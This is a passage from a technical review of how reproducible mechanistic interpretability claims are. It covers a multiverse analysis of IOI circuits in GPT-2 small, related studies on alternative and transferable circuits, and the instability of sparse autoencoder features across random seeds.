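| Ablation | 7 |
| Corrupted prompts | 4, for the five ablations that use them |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the sample of prompts | 5 |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold | 3 |

The ablations and corrupted prompts make 22 valid combinations, so the first five axes give 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. The metric and the threshold then determine how large a circuit to keep. There are 12 ways to choose this size for each search, so the full grid has 1,540 × 12 = 18,480 specifications.

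Mahale fixed the decision rules on 6 August, six days before the date on the paper, and put a timestamped plan in a public repository before the main run. The plan included two draft abstracts, one for each direction the result could take. Mahale would call the claims unstable only if the flip rate and its whole confidence interval exceeded 20%.

More than half of the grid produced nothing. One of the seven search objectives crashed in all 220 of its searches because of an error inside the library. Mahale left it unrepaired, since the aim was to test the library as published. That left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold, so only 7,561 produced a claim. Survival depended heavily on the metric:

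| Metric | Produced a claim, of 3,960 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (how much the model loses without the circuit) | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 68% |
| Sufficiency (how well the circuit does alone) | 877 | 78% |

Comprehensiveness was supposed to supply a quarter of the results but supplied 52%. Mahale had noticed the imbalance in a small trial and disclosed it before finalizing the plan, so the rule was not adjusted to produce a result. But the rule still affects every pooled number. For a reader who cares mainly about whether a circuit can do the task alone, the relevant measure is sufficiency, which accounts for 12% of the pooled claims.

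### Early layers or late layers

Two specifications drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time (confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The maximum for nine possible statements is 89%. The most common statement came from 41.1% of the specifications that produced a claim, or 20% of all 15,840 specifications that Mahale ran.

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
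| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | **41.1%** |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | **28.5%** | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The two most common statements attribute the same behaviour of the same model to opposite ends of the network. Mahale writes that they "contradict". The statements do, but the word may exaggerate the disagreement between the circuits. A good description of Wang and colleagues' circuit would mention both the heads that detect the repeated name and the later heads that copy the other name. When a claim map has to name one dominant band, a modest shift in emphasis can produce contradictory statements.

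Mahale expected critics to attack the map and tested some alternatives. Moving the boundaries between size classes kept the flip rate between 70% and 77%, and four of the alternatives gave a higher rate than the original. Dropping size from the statement, so that it names only a band of layers, lowered the flip rate to 57%. The simplest statement for an affected person has only two possible versions, yet it still differed in 39.5% of pairs, where the maximum is 50%. The precise wording therefore matters less than one might expect. But all of these maps reduce a circuit to a few labels, and one that could return "early and late layers together" might have produced more agreement.

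### How circuit size distorts the comparison

The surviving circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections. As a baseline, Mahale generated 1,000 multiverses whose circuits were the same sizes as the real ones but had connections drawn at random from the whole network. The study's plan included the prediction that the flip rates of real and random circuits would be indistinguishable.

The prediction failed in an odd direction. The pooled flip rate was 73.2% for real circuits and 67.7% for random ones, as if a careful search gave less consistent answers than a lottery. Mahale did not accept this at face value, and the results for each size show why:

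| Connections in the circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random draw of 1,000 connections touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so the claim map can return only one statement. Since 45% of the circuits have at least 1,000 connections, almost half of every random multiverse consists of identical statements, which lowers its pooled flip rate. Real circuits concentrate on fewer components, so they touch all 156 only at 5,000 connections.

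Comparing only pairs of circuits with the same number of connections is fairer and gives a flip rate of 27.5% for real circuits and 42.3% for random ones, so the search does better than chance. Also removing size from the statement changes the rate for real circuits only slightly, to 27.1%.

Even the 27.5% flip rate needs care, because it is an average over pairs and about 40% of them come from the two largest sizes, where every circuit gets the same statement whatever the search found. Leaving out those pairs raises the flip rate to 45%. The calculation therefore removes one effect of circuit size but introduces another, because pairs of circuits that touch nearly everything count as agreeing.

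The largest circuits also explain much of the contradiction between early and late layers. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections received the same statement, and the counts leave "early layers, distributed" as the only plausible candidate. If so, these circuits make up 87% of those behind the most common claim in the study. For a circuit that touches nearly every component, "early layers" is more a default label than a finding. Among the remaining 4,869 circuits, 68% have statements about the late layers, 19% about the early ones and 13% about the middle ones. That is well short of a consensus, but looks much less like an even split between opposite accounts.

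Size also distorts the overlap between circuits. The median Jaccard overlap was 4%, and only 1% of pairs overlapped by more than 80%. Two random circuits of 200 connections, the median size, would overlap by about 0.3%, so the real circuits share more than chance would predict. But a circuit of 10 connections entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1%. In about 47% of all pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not exceed 4% even if the search ranked the connections identically. The median therefore mostly reflects the range of sizes and is weak evidence that the searches found different mechanisms. Mahale has separate evidence that they did, because agreement between circuits on which individual prompts they got right was hardly above chance.

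### Very small circuits

A third of the circuits in the pool have ten connections. Ten connections can touch at most 20 components, fewer than the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The smallest circuits gave the right answer on about 51% of prompts, roughly the same as guessing between the two names.

Few researchers would publish such a circuit as an explanation of the task. These circuits probably survived because of the comprehensiveness metric. Removing ten vital connections can ruin the model's answer, even though those ten connections cannot produce the answer alone. The circuits may show which connections the model needs without explaining well how it does the task.

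The instability is more worrying in the middle of the table, where the circuits are of a size that researchers might publish. Circuits with 50 to 2,000 connections make up a quarter of the pool, and their flip rate is between 43% and 58% at every size in that range. These circuits are neither tiny nor large enough to touch everything, and comparing them at equal size removes the main artefact. Their flip rates are better evidence of unstable claims than the headline figure of 73%, though they come from only 1,888 specifications.

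### Size and claim depend on different choices

Mahale also measured which choices account for the differences in circuit size, using a statistical model of the logarithm of the number of connections. The combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variation. The ablation alone added 4%, the threshold another 4%, and the metric less than 1%.

The ranking for the claim is different. The table below gives the within-group flip rate, the disagreement that remains when both analysts in a pair share one choice:

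| Choice that everyone shares | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The metric can affect size so little and the claim so much because the claim map discards most of the information about size and adds information about location. A change of ablation that doubles a circuit from 5,000 to 10,000 connections leaves the statement unchanged. A choice that moves a circuit without resizing it can change the statement, since two circuits with exactly ten connections can lie in different layers. Almost half of the pairs at that size get different statements.

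Part of the contrast comes from how Mahale compared the choices. The 79% is for the ablation and the corrupted prompts in combination, but the table shows the results of fixing each one separately. Sharing only the ablation reduces disagreement by about three percentage points, and the ablation alone also accounts for little of the variation in size. Nobody knows how much disagreement would remain if analysts agreed on both.

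The 59.4% flip rate among pairs with a shared metric is mostly a result about comprehensiveness, because the rate counts pairs and comprehensiveness produced enough claims to supply 77% of them. If the flip rate for comprehensiveness were 70%, the other three metrics would average only 23%. A regulator who wanted to standardise on logit difference would need that metric's own flip rate, which could be much lower or higher than 59.4%.

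In the last row of Mahale's grid, sharing the sample removes less than a tenth of a percentage point of disagreement. This small difference doesn't rule out an effect of the sample on the claim, because most pairs that share a sample still differ in other choices, as with the metric in the invented example. Wu and colleagues did find that circuits change when a researcher draws a new batch of prompts.

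### Whether the specifications ask the same question

Mahale's flip rate remains 70.1% even when the ablation is shared. This seems to answer the objection that the whole result can be dismissed because every clear question has its own ablation, so analysts with different ablations were never going to agree.

It does answer the simplest version of the objection. Zero ablation never uses a corrupted prompt, so it makes up only one of the 22 combinations of ablation and corrupted prompts. In the grid as planned, about 9% of pairs compare zero ablation with another type, far too few to produce a flip rate of 73%. AutoCircuit's documentation, in *3) Other Features*, lists only three basic types of ablation (resample, zero and mean), so most of Mahale's seven are presumably different ways to compute a mean.

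But analysts who use the same ablation can still ask different questions, because their corrupted prompts may trace different information. The metric can change the question even more, since comprehensiveness tests whether the model depends on the circuit to do the task, while sufficiency tests whether the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model.

Fixing these choices one at a time isn't enough to show whether they cause the disagreement. Suppose ablation A gives "early" with one kind of corrupted prompt and "late" with another, and ablation B does the reverse. Half of all pairs of analyses then disagree. Half still disagree if everyone uses the same ablation or the same kind of corrupted prompt, but none disagree if everyone shares both choices. Ablation and corrupted prompts together strongly affect circuit size in Mahale's data, so the claims could show a similar pattern.

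Answering this directly would require fixing the ablation, the corrupted prompts and the metric together. That would divide the 7,561 claims into at most 88 groups, averaging 86 or more claims each, which should be enough for a useful estimate. Any remaining disagreement within groups would come from the search objective, the threshold, the prompt variant and the sample. A question about GPT-2 small hardly determines any of these choices, so a high flip rate within groups would be difficult to attribute to analysts asking different questions. Until someone does this calculation, the 73.2% is best read as the disagreement among analysts who have agreed on a tool and a task but not on a precise question. Analysts working for different companies may well be in that position, but the figure overstates the uncertainty about any one question.

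### The filability rule

Mahale calls a claim "filable" if its modal share is at least 1 − *α*, the pass mark used in the invented example. The study fixed three values of the tolerance *α* in advance, 5%, 10% and 20%, which require modal shares of at least 95%, 90% and 80%. The main claim's modal share is 41.1%. All six combinations of audience and level of detail fall below even the 80% pass mark, and the closest, the two-version statement for affected people, reaches 73%.

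To use the rule, a company would list its analysis choices with a citation for every level, publish its claim map as code, run the grid, and report the modal share along with the flip rate and failure rate for each level. It would also break down any pooled figure by circuit size. One advantage is that the regulator would not have to decide which ablation is correct, a question interpretability researchers have not settled.

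The company, however, would write the list. A citation justifies including a level, but the rule doesn't require the company to include inconvenient ones. The company could also make its claim vaguer until enough specifications agree. A regulator could limit both problems by setting the list and the claim's level of detail itself, but it would then have to make some of the technical judgements the rule was meant to spare it.

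The rule also lets a claim pass when agreement between specifications is uninformative. If a company considered only circuits with 5,000 or more connections, every specification in Mahale's pool would return the same statement and the claim would pass with a modal share of 100%. A collection of random circuits with 1,000 connections each would also pass at 100%. One remedy, suggested by Mahale's own baseline, is to require that random circuits of the same sizes fail the test that the real ones pass.

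The CIRCUS method, from its developer's post *The Parliament in the Model*, would instead give a company one circuit to describe, made of the connections that most analyses share. But in a pool like Mahale's, a circuit of 10,000 connections would add support to a thousand times as many connections as a circuit of ten, so the consensus would depend heavily on the circuits that include almost everything. Analysts would need to consider circuit size here too.

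### One model and one task

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and no company would use it to make high-risk decisions. Mahale chose it because most earlier work on unstable circuits uses models of that scale. A larger model has more components, so its circuits could differ more in layer and size, but nobody can predict from this grid whether the flip rate would rise or fall. Agreement may also be unusually high or low on the IOI task, and a second task has been designed but not run.

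Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from a different family. The plan has 924 searches, uses three random seeds instead of five, and states which results would count as a replication and which as a refutation. Mahale promised to report the outcome in a revision, whatever it is. Neither the revision nor a reply by other researchers appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the study's conclusions still depend on one researcher's grid and one software library.

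## Tests of whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Two analysts can find circuits that share almost no connections and both be right, if many different subsets of the network's connections can do the same job. The low overlap between Mahale's circuits would then reflect the searches more than the model. But the circuits could also be different mechanisms, or bad descriptions of the model. Comparing the lists of connections can't distinguish these three cases, so researchers have to test what the circuits do.

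### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria would identify a single explanation even if a researcher could check every candidate. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, so it is small enough to search exhaustively.

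They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR without error. Then they tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but AND if the threshold is 0.7. They kept every interpretation that stayed consistent through the later layers, an average of about 536 per circuit.

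They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". For each version, they looked for neurons that carry the intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the neurons, and comparing the outputs. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total. A researcher who tried only one algorithm would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to try the other.

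When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

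Some of these differences are trivial, since adding one harmless connection to a perfect circuit makes another perfect circuit. The two algorithms for XOR differ more seriously because they imply different intermediate computations in the network. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability, by analogy with statistical models whose parameters no amount of data can determine. They accept that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. However, it is important for a multiverse analysis because different specifications may still give different results, however carefully researchers work.

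### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, yet they share only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. It is very low, but about twice the 46 connections that two random sets of these sizes would share. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

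Chen and colleagues' explanation treats the model's preference for the right name as a sum of small contributions, one from each connection. Suppose five connections contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model chooses the right name when the total is at least 5. The fifth connection is enough alone, as are the first and fourth together, or the second and third. With more than 32,000 connections, the number of sufficient subsets is enormous. Chen and colleagues prove that faithful circuits with low overlap must exist if the contributions are roughly additive and the model prefers the right answer by a clear margin.

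This explains why a search can keep finding new circuits, but it is an odd reason to call them competing mechanisms, since all the subsets belong to the same sum. They also found that removing the first circuit from the full model cuts accuracy to 46%, roughly chance, even though it leaves in place 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections and about 30,000 others. An independent second mechanism should have kept working. The search rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, so the failure is partly by design, but it still means the two circuits are not redundant copies of each other.

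The test for a good circuit may also be too easy. From the 11 common connections, Chen and colleagues extracted a three-connection circuit that runs from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output. It gets 86.7% of prompts right. Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the score of every name in the prompt. "John" appears twice, so its score falls further and "Mary" ends up with the higher score. The path does matter to the full model, where removing any one of the three connections leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher but removing any two cuts it to about 31%. But this doesn't make the three connections a good account of the task, because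 they pass the test without doing most of what the full model does.

Fewer alternative circuits pass a stricter test. Among circuits found with the search method Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap was 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues also varied the search order, which almost nobody reports. ACDC, the automatic search method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. If either of two connections can do a job, ACDC discards the one it tries first and then has to keep the other. The order of the heads within a layer is only a numbering convention, so Chen and colleagues shuffled it. At the same threshold, the circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 appeared in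 all of them. With edge attribution patching, the circuits changed when only the names in the prompts changed. Search order is a clear case of principled equivalence in Del Giudice and Gangestad's scheme, so every order belongs in the same multiverse.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Researchers can test whether two circuits do the same thing by checking whether a circuit found under one condition works under another. Alireza Bayat Makou and three colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each prompt lists five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth. The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control mixture of the four. The team extracted 75 circuits across these five conditions, three samples of prompts and five Pythia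 models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters).

The circuits looked slightly specialised when compared by their connections. In every model, pairs of circuits for the same frequency band overlapped more than pairs for different bands, though only by 0.01 to 0.03. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also somewhat bigger. A researcher with one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have reported two mechanisms.

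But the circuits mostly worked on each other's words. In the four larger models, moving a circuit to the other conditions lowered its accuracy by only two or three percentage points on average. The largest model had one larger gap, with circuits for common words scoring 72% on rarer words and circuits found on those rarer words scoring about 83%. The team attributes this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. In a repeat of the study on subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well, but the difference in size disappeared and the accuracy gap reversed in four of the five models.

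The team then looked for connections shared across the five conditions. Those that appeared in all five were not enough, giving only 12% accuracy in the largest model. Adding those that appeared in at least three closed at least 99% of the gap between the all-five set and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. So most of what a circuit needs recurs across word frequencies, although the exact list of connections varies between searches.

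Another result is weaker than it sounds. The team added one band's "band-specific" connections, which the paper defines as those found in only one condition, to the strict core. These connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own band. However, the reported gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the added set seems to have included everything outside the strict core. Many of those connections appear in three or four conditions, so it's no surprise that they help several bands.

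The team also replaced the model's internal state at the last word of a prompt with the state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, this switched the output to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. But in two of those models, this result comes from the last layer, where the state at that position already almost determines the output.

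### A control with two known mechanisms

To check that the test doesn't always report "same mechanism", the team built a case where the answer should be "different". They trained ten small networks on a task in which the first token of the prompt selects one of two rules. One rule is to copy a word from the prompt, and the other is to ignore most of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall from the table, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse, so the two rules used different parts of the network.

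The team ran the same search and transfer tests on these six networks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Adding one rule's connections did not help with the other rule. The transfer ratio was −0.06, compared with at least 0.81 across word frequencies.

The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are completely separate, but it is less clear whether it would detect a partial difference in an ordinary language model. The team also chose the copying task because its rule is the same for every word, which makes it a favourable case for finding a single mechanism. The study shows that different connections can carry out the same computation, but not how often this happens on tasks that models might solve in several ways.

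### How the evaluation changes the answer

The copying study scores a circuit by keeping only the connections that the search selected. Many other studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including ones that the search rejected. Switching to this looser rule raises the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points in the largest model, from 12% to nearly perfect, and by 22 points in the smallest. The looser rule makes an incomplete circuit look complete and two different circuits look equally good, so a multiverse that included both rules would combine results that answer different questions.

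The evidence for a single mechanism is good under resample ablation, which the main results use, and weaker under mean or zero ablation. In the three largest models, the strict core's accuracy is between 12% and 51% under resample ablation and at most 0.5% under mean ablation. The team found no significant advantage for a circuit's own band under mean ablation, but this is poor evidence that there is none, because the measured advantage in those three models was larger and noisier than under resample ablation (5 to 7 points, compared with 2 to 3). Zero ablation gave almost no advantage, but it also reduced the same three models' accuracy to nearly zero, so there was little left to compare.

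### Parts that every task needs

Transfer can succeed merely because the circuit consists of parts the model needs for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this on six tasks, from two-digit addition to school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, it finds a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, then builds a task circuit from the parts that appear in at least half of those circuits. It does this with two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, which differ in how they compute slopes.

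Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. Specificity is the extra accuracy a task loses when the researcher removes its own circuit instead of another task's.

| Unit | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, relevance patching | Specificity, EAP-IG | Specificity, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 89% | 78% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
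| Single neurons in MLP blocks | 4% | 5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are stable from prompt to prompt, but removing the circuit for another task hurts addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. In one of the Llama models, all six task circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but hardly any neuron recurs across the task's prompts.

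These conclusions about heads and MLP blocks also hold when mean ablation replaces zero ablation. The specificity figures become 1.6 and 6.9 points, and the losses from removing a circuit correlate at 0.97 between the two ablations.

Overlap can be a poor guide to whether circuits share a mechanism. Circuits that the two search methods found for the same task overlap by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56. Equating overlap with shared mechanism would therefore imply that addition and the IOI task work alike and that two analyses of addition had found different mechanisms. A transfer test needs an unrelated task for comparison for the same reason. If a circuit for rare words also supports arithmetic, its success on common words is weak evidence that rare and common words share a mechanism.

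### Kappa and the conflict with Mahale's result

Mahale considered the objection that a circuit search merely samples from a set of interchangeable circuits, and rejected it because the circuits get different prompts right. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two circuits each get 90 of 100 prompts right. By chance, both would be right on 81 prompts and both wrong on one, for 82 agreements.

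| Mistakes in common, out of 10 each | Prompts on which they agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

An agreement of 82% is no better than chance. Mahale's circuits agree on 60.3% of prompts, and chance would give about 59.7%, so kappa is 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, whereas Bayat Makou's team concludes that theirs are.

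| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency; sample of prompts | Seven analysis choices, including the ablation and the corrupted prompts |
| Task | Copying a word | IOI |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Connections per circuit | About 400 to 4,000 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 80% to 97% in the four larger models | 51% to 95%, rising with size |
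| Main evidence | Average accuracy after transfer | Agreement on individual prompts |
| Raw agreement | 78% to 93% in the four larger models | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 for the same band; 0.15 to 0.27 for different bands | 0.015 |

The last row makes the conflict look smaller, because even the circuits that transfer well have low kappas. Most of their raw agreement comes from all of them usually being right, and they do not reliably fail on the same prompts.

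In the same row, kappa is near zero for circuits for the same frequency band, although they should agree at least as well as circuits for different bands. This is probably because each of the three samples had its own test prompts. Two circuits for the same band always come from different samples, so the calculation would compare their results on unrelated prompts. Even identical circuits would then agree only at chance level.

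Mahale used the same agreement measures and described the random seed as a source of "evaluation-set variability", but doesn't state whether the two circuits in a pair were tested on the same prompts. If the prompts changed with the seed and the prompt variant, only about one pair in ten had the same prompts. The rest would agree at chance, and the pooled kappa would be roughly a tenth of the kappa for properly matched pairs. A pooled value of 0.015 would then correspond to about 0.15, the bottom of the range in the copying study. This is a conjecture, but Mahale could check it without rerunning the model by recomputing kappa within one seed and one prompt variant. Mismatched prompts would also help explain why kappa stays below 0.05 at every circuit size, even for circuits with almost a third of the model's connections.

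Other differences probably contribute. Mahale's many ten-connection circuits perform close to chance, and independent random guesses have an expected kappa of zero whatever mechanism produced them. Mahale's pairs also usually differ in their ablation or corrupted prompts, while the copying study kept the search method and the ablation fixed. If Mahale scored each circuit with the ablation used to find it, the same set of connections could succeed on different prompts in two specifications. The IOI task may also involve more than one mechanism. When Chen and colleagues treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks, they found that circuits could avoid all three connections of their smallest circuit, and Wu and colleagues found different circuits for different templates.

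### An experiment that could decide

A researcher could take Mahale's circuits with 200 to 2,000 connections, keep those that match the full model's answer on at least 90% of a new set of prompts, and score them all on the same prompts with the same ablation. The score should be the logit difference on each prompt, because when nearly every answer is right, scoring answers only as right or wrong discards most of the information. The researcher would then correlate these scores between circuits.

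The correlations need two reference points. One is the correlation between circuits from repeated runs of the same search, which gives a realistic maximum. The other is the correlation between circuits for two known mechanisms in the same network, like the ones in the copying study's control. If circuits from different specifications agree as well as circuits from repeated runs, Mahale's circuits are interchangeable. If they agree no better than circuits for two known mechanisms, Mahale is right that they are different mechanisms. The researcher should repeat the comparison under a second type of ablation, since the copying study's results changed with the type used.

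Agreement would still not show whether the model contains several separate pathways or one distributed pathway that the circuits sample. The researcher could test this by removing one circuit's unique connections from the full model and checking whether the other circuit still does the task there. Chen and colleagues' removal result suggests that it often would not.

### What a multiverse should compare

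Comparing connections makes sense only if the claim is about connections. A researcher who says "these 200 connections do the task" should report how many of them remain in the circuit after each change of specification. The circuits compared should be the same size, and the overlap between repeated runs should be reported alongside. For other claims, low overlap in connections is weak evidence of disagreement.

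Comparing behaviour suits a claim such as "the model handles rare and common words in the same way". It needs shared prompts and an unrelated task for comparison. Behaviour is also the natural first test in every other multiverse, because a circuit that cannot do the task should not count for or against a claim about how the model does it. The researcher must set the pass mark in advance, high enough to exclude circuits that rely on tricks, like the three-connection circuit.

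For most published findings, the main comparison should be the stated claim, since readers will remember it. Mahale predicted that statements would differ between specifications by at least 10 percentage points more than behaviour does. The pooled figures, 73% for statements and 40% for behaviour, easily support this, but they have different maximums because there are nine possible statements and only two verdicts on a prompt. Among circuits of equal size, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and reversed at five of those. A multiverse analysis should report both figures, but the difference between them has no clear meaning.

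A claim that changes with the choice of circuit is unreliable even if the circuits are interchangeable. In the XOR network, one perfect test supports "A or B, but not both" and another supports "A without B, or B without A". A researcher who publishes either one as the network's algorithm has gone beyond the evidence, and a high flip rate would be a correct sign of that. The same applies to a company that attributes a decision to a model's early layers when an equally good circuit attributes it to the late ones. The defensible claim is whatever the well-behaved circuits have in common, even if that is less specific.

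## Evidence from dictionaries, steering vectors and model training

Training a dictionary twice on the same data with different random seeds produces two different lists of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of features appeared under different seeds, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one component of the language model Llama 3 8B. No seed is better justified than another, so the choice of seed is a clear case of principled equivalence. A claim that the model "has" a certain feature should therefore survive a change of seed, and most features in that experiment would fail this test.

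Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Patrick Leask and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by varying dictionary width. They found that features differed between small and large dictionaries and that features from different dictionaries could be merged, so they argued that dictionary features are not canonical units of analysis.

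### Features that reappear and features that don't

An average such as 30% hides large differences between features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. Every feature has a direction in activation space. They took each feature in one dictionary and checked whether each of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The reappearance rate of feature *i* is

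$$\hat{p}_i=\frac{\text{other dictionaries with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

They call a feature stable if this rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average rate was about 0.75, but relatively few features were near it, because many reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none.

Stable features often respond to phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations, while unstable ones tend to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Div". The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Unstable features also matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues disabled four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than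 disabling the stable ones did.

A feature with a convincing description may not reappear. When dictionaries were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still scored well on the automatic test of their descriptions, but a far smaller share of features was stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the features are unstable because each dictionary represents the same part of activation space with different axes. Similarly, two people can describe every point on a flat map even if one uses north and east and the other uses north-east and north-west. The map corresponds to a subspace, which is the set of all points that can be reached by combining given directions. As this explanation predicts, the main subspaces spanned by unstable features in one run approximated those in other runs well.

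They also showed that this mechanism can produce instability, using artificial data made from 80 features with independent directions and 20 features that all lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises in the same way.

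The evidence therefore supports a claim about the subspace, which is much less specific than a claim about a single feature. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and by one measure the unstable features spread over roughly 450 to 500 of them. A researcher can say that different dictionaries recover the same subspace, but not that one feature inside it is the model's detector for "Div".

### Layer, width and sparsity

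Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement across three models, three layers of each and three widths. Each cell below gives the percentage of stable features, then the percentage of unstable ones:

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34 / 22 | 36 / 16 | 39 / 9 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45 / 8 | 44 / 7 | 43 / 5 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48 / 3 | 47 / 4 | 43 / 4 |
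| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42 / 14 | 56 / 11 | 63 / 5 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51 / 6 | 57 / 10 | 32 / 47 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46 / 6 | 53 / 8 | 46 / 11 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 65 / 4 | 65 / 3 | 59 / 2 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 56 / 1 | 55 / 1 | 48 / 2 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68 / 1 | 63 / 1 | 51 / 2 |

The effect of dictionary width depends on the layer. In layer 4 of Pythia, quadrupling the width raises the share of stable features from 42% to 63%, so a researcher who tested only that layer would recommend wide dictionaries. In layer 7, the same change lowers the share from 51% to 32%. The wider dictionary in layer 7 has 47% unstable features, which is so far from neighbouring results that something may have gone wrong in training, but greater width also lowers the stable share in every layer of Gemma.

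A dictionary's design and sparsity setting also affect how stable its features are, though Gerasimov and colleagues varied these only in layer 7 of GPT-2. The popular TopK design keeps a fixed number of active features for each token. Raising that number from 32 to 80 cut the stable share from 62% to 50%. The older design, which uses a sparsity penalty, was more stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. Set to about 62 active features, it had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but its reconstructions were worse. But JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each feature, matched the best TopK reconstruction with 4% unstable features instead of 12%.

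Differences of a few points deserve little weight, because two of the paper's tables give different stable shares, 45% and 52%, for what looks like the same GPT-2 setting.

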